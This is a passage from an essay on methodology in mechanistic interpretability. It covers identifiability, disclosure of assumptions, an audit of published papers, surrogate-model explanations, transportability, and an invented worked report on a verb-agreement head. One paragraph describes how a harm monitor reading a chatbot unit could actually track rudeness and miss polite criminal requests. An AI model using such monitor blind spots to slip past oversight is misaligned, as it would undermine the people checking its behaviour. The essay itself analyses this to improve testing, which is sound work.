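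| Automated feature descriptions | The feature stands for the concept named | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is the mechanism | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts |

The paper places all three claims, including uniqueness, at the counterfactual level, the highest of Pearl's three. Uniqueness fits poorly there because whether another circuit would do equally well is not a question about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper's own appendix describes the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of levels.

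The same difficulty affects their pilot study of published claims, which counted "the circuit" as counterfactual wording. Reclassifying 12 claims that seemed too strong only because of a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the share of claims with a gap between wording and evidence from 53.5% to 47.0%. Language models classified the claims, and their agreement on how strong the wording was reached 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

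For claims about unique concepts, Joshi and colleagues use causal representation learning, the study of when data determine hidden variables. Researchers in this field assume that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c), and try to recover c up to the order and scale of its entries. This is impossible without further structure, which can come from interventions, natural variation between times or settings, or restrictions such as sparsity.

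Suppose activations are x = su + tv, where s is the sentiment of a text, t is its topic, and u and v are unknown directions. A researcher compares x within pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together by the same amount, every difference lies along u + v, and the researcher cannot recover either direction. If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences lie along u or v, which determines both directions up to scale. The students' forgetting model needed practice of one concept at a time for much the same reason.

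Even for a uniquely recovered variable, Joshi and colleagues still require an intervention to show that the model uses it.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu summarise their position as "Validation is not identification." A score such as faithfulness describes what happened when somebody intervened. An identification assumption is a reason why that result points to one mechanism and not another. They list assumptions for four families of methods:

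| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every causal route. The patch does not activate a normally dormant route. The metric captures the behaviour in question. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the model's own features. Features cannot be split into simpler ones. Each stands for one concept. No feature that matters is missing. |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives interventions. The search has found a real match and not an artefact. |
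| Probing with ablation | A few neurons or a small subspace hold the concept. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

They would then require five things of a paper:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
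4. For each core assumption, the authors provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what remains of the conclusions if key assumptions fail.

Their summary of the position also asks authors to test or stress at least one core assumption.

Several entries in the table look more like conclusions than assumptions. Someone who claims to have found the whole circuit can hardly assume that it is complete, and many papers on sparse autoencoders set out to show that each feature stands for one concept. By contrast, medical studies usually assume that no unmeasured confounder exists, which is a separate claim from the effect being estimated. Patching also relies on assumptions that are separate from its conclusions, such as the absence of dormant routes, and these seem the most useful to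 disclose.

The list for sparse autoencoders also assumes that a model has features of its own to recover. Joshi and colleagues avoid this assumption by treating identifiability as a claim about which structure the available experiments can determine, regardless of which entities "really" exist.

Lin and Liu's best example of a hidden assumption comes from Leask and colleagues, who compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one, which could mean only that the smaller one was incomplete. Features of the larger autoencoder could also be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's features. This is a more serious problem because it conflicts directly with the assumption that features cannot be split.

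### An audit of published papers

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. Two of the abstracts made an explicit causal claim without naming a basis for it, and the other eight implied a causal claim.

| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account of identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Test that could refute an assumption | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

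The researchers chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts do not measure how common these practices are. Some of the codes are debatable. The audit records no test of assumptions for the paper on the GPT-2 name circuit, although that paper includes a completeness test for missing heads. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and colleagues did not publish until a year later.

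Two coders then independently assessed 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the papers, and judged that either 19 or 26 used a validation score instead, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. An abstract has no room for such a section, so the count of zero was close to guaranteed and is not evidence about the full texts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders did not see the full texts, but still call the absence of such sections their robust finding.

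The coders' agreement was modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of causal claim, 0.52 for tests, 0.43 for the misuse of validation scores and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. A later recoding agreed with the settled labels on disclosure hardly more than expected by chance (0.08). Lin and Liu read the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little to judge. As Lin and Liu say, the case for disclosure therefore has to rest more on the argument for it than on these counts.

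### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an explanation a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to answer questions about a network. Whoever fits one makes three choices:

- the queries, which are the causal questions it should answer, and how much weight each receives;
- the admissible explanations, such as circuits made of whole heads;
- the discrepancy measure D, which scores how far an answer is from the network's own.

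The risk of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where the average runs over queries q. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the queries are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

The choice of queries matters in the small network where nodes A and B both copy the input X and either alone can make the output 1. Suppose X is 0 or 1 equally often. The table compares the risk when the ordinary output is the only query with the risk when four interventions (setting A to 0 or 1, or B to 0 or 1) are added with equal weight. An explanation fixes any node it leaves out at 0.

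| Explanation | Ordinary output only | With four interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both nodes | 0 | 0 |

The paper separates four types of failure, and all of them can occur in this network:

| Failure | Example in the two-node network | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Three test inputs all happen to be 0, so even "neither node" looks perfect | More data, corrections for multiple tests |
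| Misspecification | Only single-node explanations are admissible, so the lowest risk with interventions is 0.2 | Admit other explanations |
| Non-identifiability | On ordinary outputs, three explanations have zero risk | More queries, or fewer admissible explanations |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | A always equals the output, and someone reports that the network needs A | Ablate A, or change the claim |

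The paper proposes that authors report the remaining risk, the uncertainty, a comparison with a computational null, and, where several explanations fit, all of them instead of one. Authors could still choose a short list of admissible explanations on which their preferred one does best, but readers would be able to see that the list was short. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

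### Usefulness without a unique mechanism

Many researchers prefer to judge interpretability by what it helps them do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem it ultimately wants to solve. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only when those fail. Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025, summarises the more modest hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps.

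On this view, an engineer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests can use any edit that works, without knowing whether another would have worked too. Joshi and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a particular fact requires identifying the individual elements within it, so how much must be identifiable depends on the use. Comparing a new method with simple baselines is also a safeguard, and would have exposed some of the weaker results on sparse autoencoders.

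*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a usefulness benchmark can still produce false discoveries if it lacks a null comparison and an estimate of uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues give the more important reply, that success on a proxy task does not show when the method will stop working. They cite edits that fail on paraphrases, steering vectors that malfunction on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that fail when the data change.

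Suppose a monitor reads one unit of a chatbot and flags all the harmful requests in a test set and none of the harmless ones. If all the harmful requests are rude and all the harmless ones are polite, the monitor would get this perfect score whether the unit responds to harm or to rudeness. If it responds to rudeness, the monitor will miss polite requests for help with a crime. Adding polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones to the test would show which one the unit responds to.

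A pragmatist can add those requests to the proxy task without mentioning identifiability, and the two camps would then run the same experiment. Writing down the equivalence class ("harm or rudeness") shows which requests to add before the monitor fails in use, but only for alternatives that somebody has thought of.

### When a finding transfers to new inputs

Causal inference has a theory of transportability, which asks when an effect measured in one setting holds in another. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common certain types of input are, and

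effect in the new setting = Σ (share of type z in the new setting) × (effect for type z).

For example, suppose ablating a head lowers a logit difference by 2.0 on short sentences and by 0.4 on long ones. In a test set with 90% short sentences, the average effect is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.84. In use, only 20% of sentences are short, and the average effect is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72. The head works as before, but anyone who expected 1.84 would conclude that the finding had failed to replicate.

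The formula assumes that length is the only difference that matters and that the test set contains both lengths. If users also write in a language missing from the tests, reweighting can't give the effect for that language.

Joshi and colleagues leave open whether such criteria could be used to predict, before a model is edited, which prompts the edit will affect, and they leave testing such predictions to future work. The claim that identifiability makes failures predictable is therefore plausible but largely untested on language models, and broad testing remains the main evidence that a finding transfers.

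### A network is not an economy

Lin and Liu base their proposal on econometrics, where papers on causal effects state their identification strategy at the start. Economists need to do this because they usually cannot set the variables they study. They may have to assume that people who received a treatment are comparable with those who did not, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

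Inside a network, both conditions normally hold by construction, because the experimenter sets the activation and separate runs do not influence each other. Measuring the effect of a specified patch on a specified input therefore requires no assumptions about confounders, and averaging over inputs adds only sampling error. This objection is right about effects, so a paper that reports only the effect of a patch needs a much shorter list than Lin and Liu's.

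*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the effect of intervening on a component is identifiable, but does not accept the further claim that the mechanism resides in that component. Experimenters can choose any intervention but cannot test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so anyone who claims to have found a complete circuit must assume that no untested combination matters.

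Nobody can verify this assumption in large networks, and some take that as a reason not to require it. Lin and Liu reply that they ask authors only to state what their interventions already depend on. Their fourth requirement can be met without an experiment, by a sentence about what would count against an assumption. This makes the rule feasible, but authors can also easily satisfy it with boilerplate. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and leave it to reviewers.

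### A completed report

The form below combines the three proposals. The model, the head and the numbers are invented. The claim is about verb agreement (as in "The key to the cabinets is") in a model with 144 heads.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 6.2 affects whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb |
| Kind of claim | About the model, at the level of intervention |
| Inputs | 500 statements with one other noun between subject and verb |
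| Estimand | Average change in the correct verb's logit minus the wrong verb's |
| Intervention | Replace the head's output just before the verb with its output for the same sentence with the subject's number changed |
| Result | A fall of 1.8 from 3.0 (95% interval 1.7 to 1.9) |
| Comparisons | A different subject of the same number: a fall of 0.1. The main patch at each of the other 143 heads: at most 0.5 |
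| Admissible explanations | Sets of whole heads, with all MLP layers intact |
| Remaining misfit | With only heads 6.2 and 8.1 active and the rest mean-ablated, the difference is 2.1 instead of 3.0 |
| Assumption A | The patch changes information about number, not about the particular noun. The same-number comparison supports this |
| Assumption B | No other head can replace head 6.2. Mean ablation contradicts this: the fall is 0.9 without head 6.2, 0.1 without head 8.1 and 2.4 without both |
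| Explanations left open | Head 8.1 acts only when head 6.2 is missing, or both always contribute and a later layer limits their combined effect |
| Transfer | With three nouns in between, the patch causes a fall of 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9). Questions and other languages are untested |
| Would count against the claim | A fall below 0.3 on new statements of the tested form |

To find the replacement, the researchers would have had to ablate head 6.2 together with each of the other 143 heads, which takes 71,500 runs (143 pairs on 500 sentences each). Testing every pair of heads would take about 5.1 million runs, and the form does not cover larger groups.

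An abstract based on this form could say that head 6.2 strongly affects verb agreement in simple statements and that head 8.1 can partly replace it. "Head 6.2 encodes grammatical number" would be shorter, but it would not lead readers to expect that the model keeps most of its preference for the correct verb when the head is disabled.
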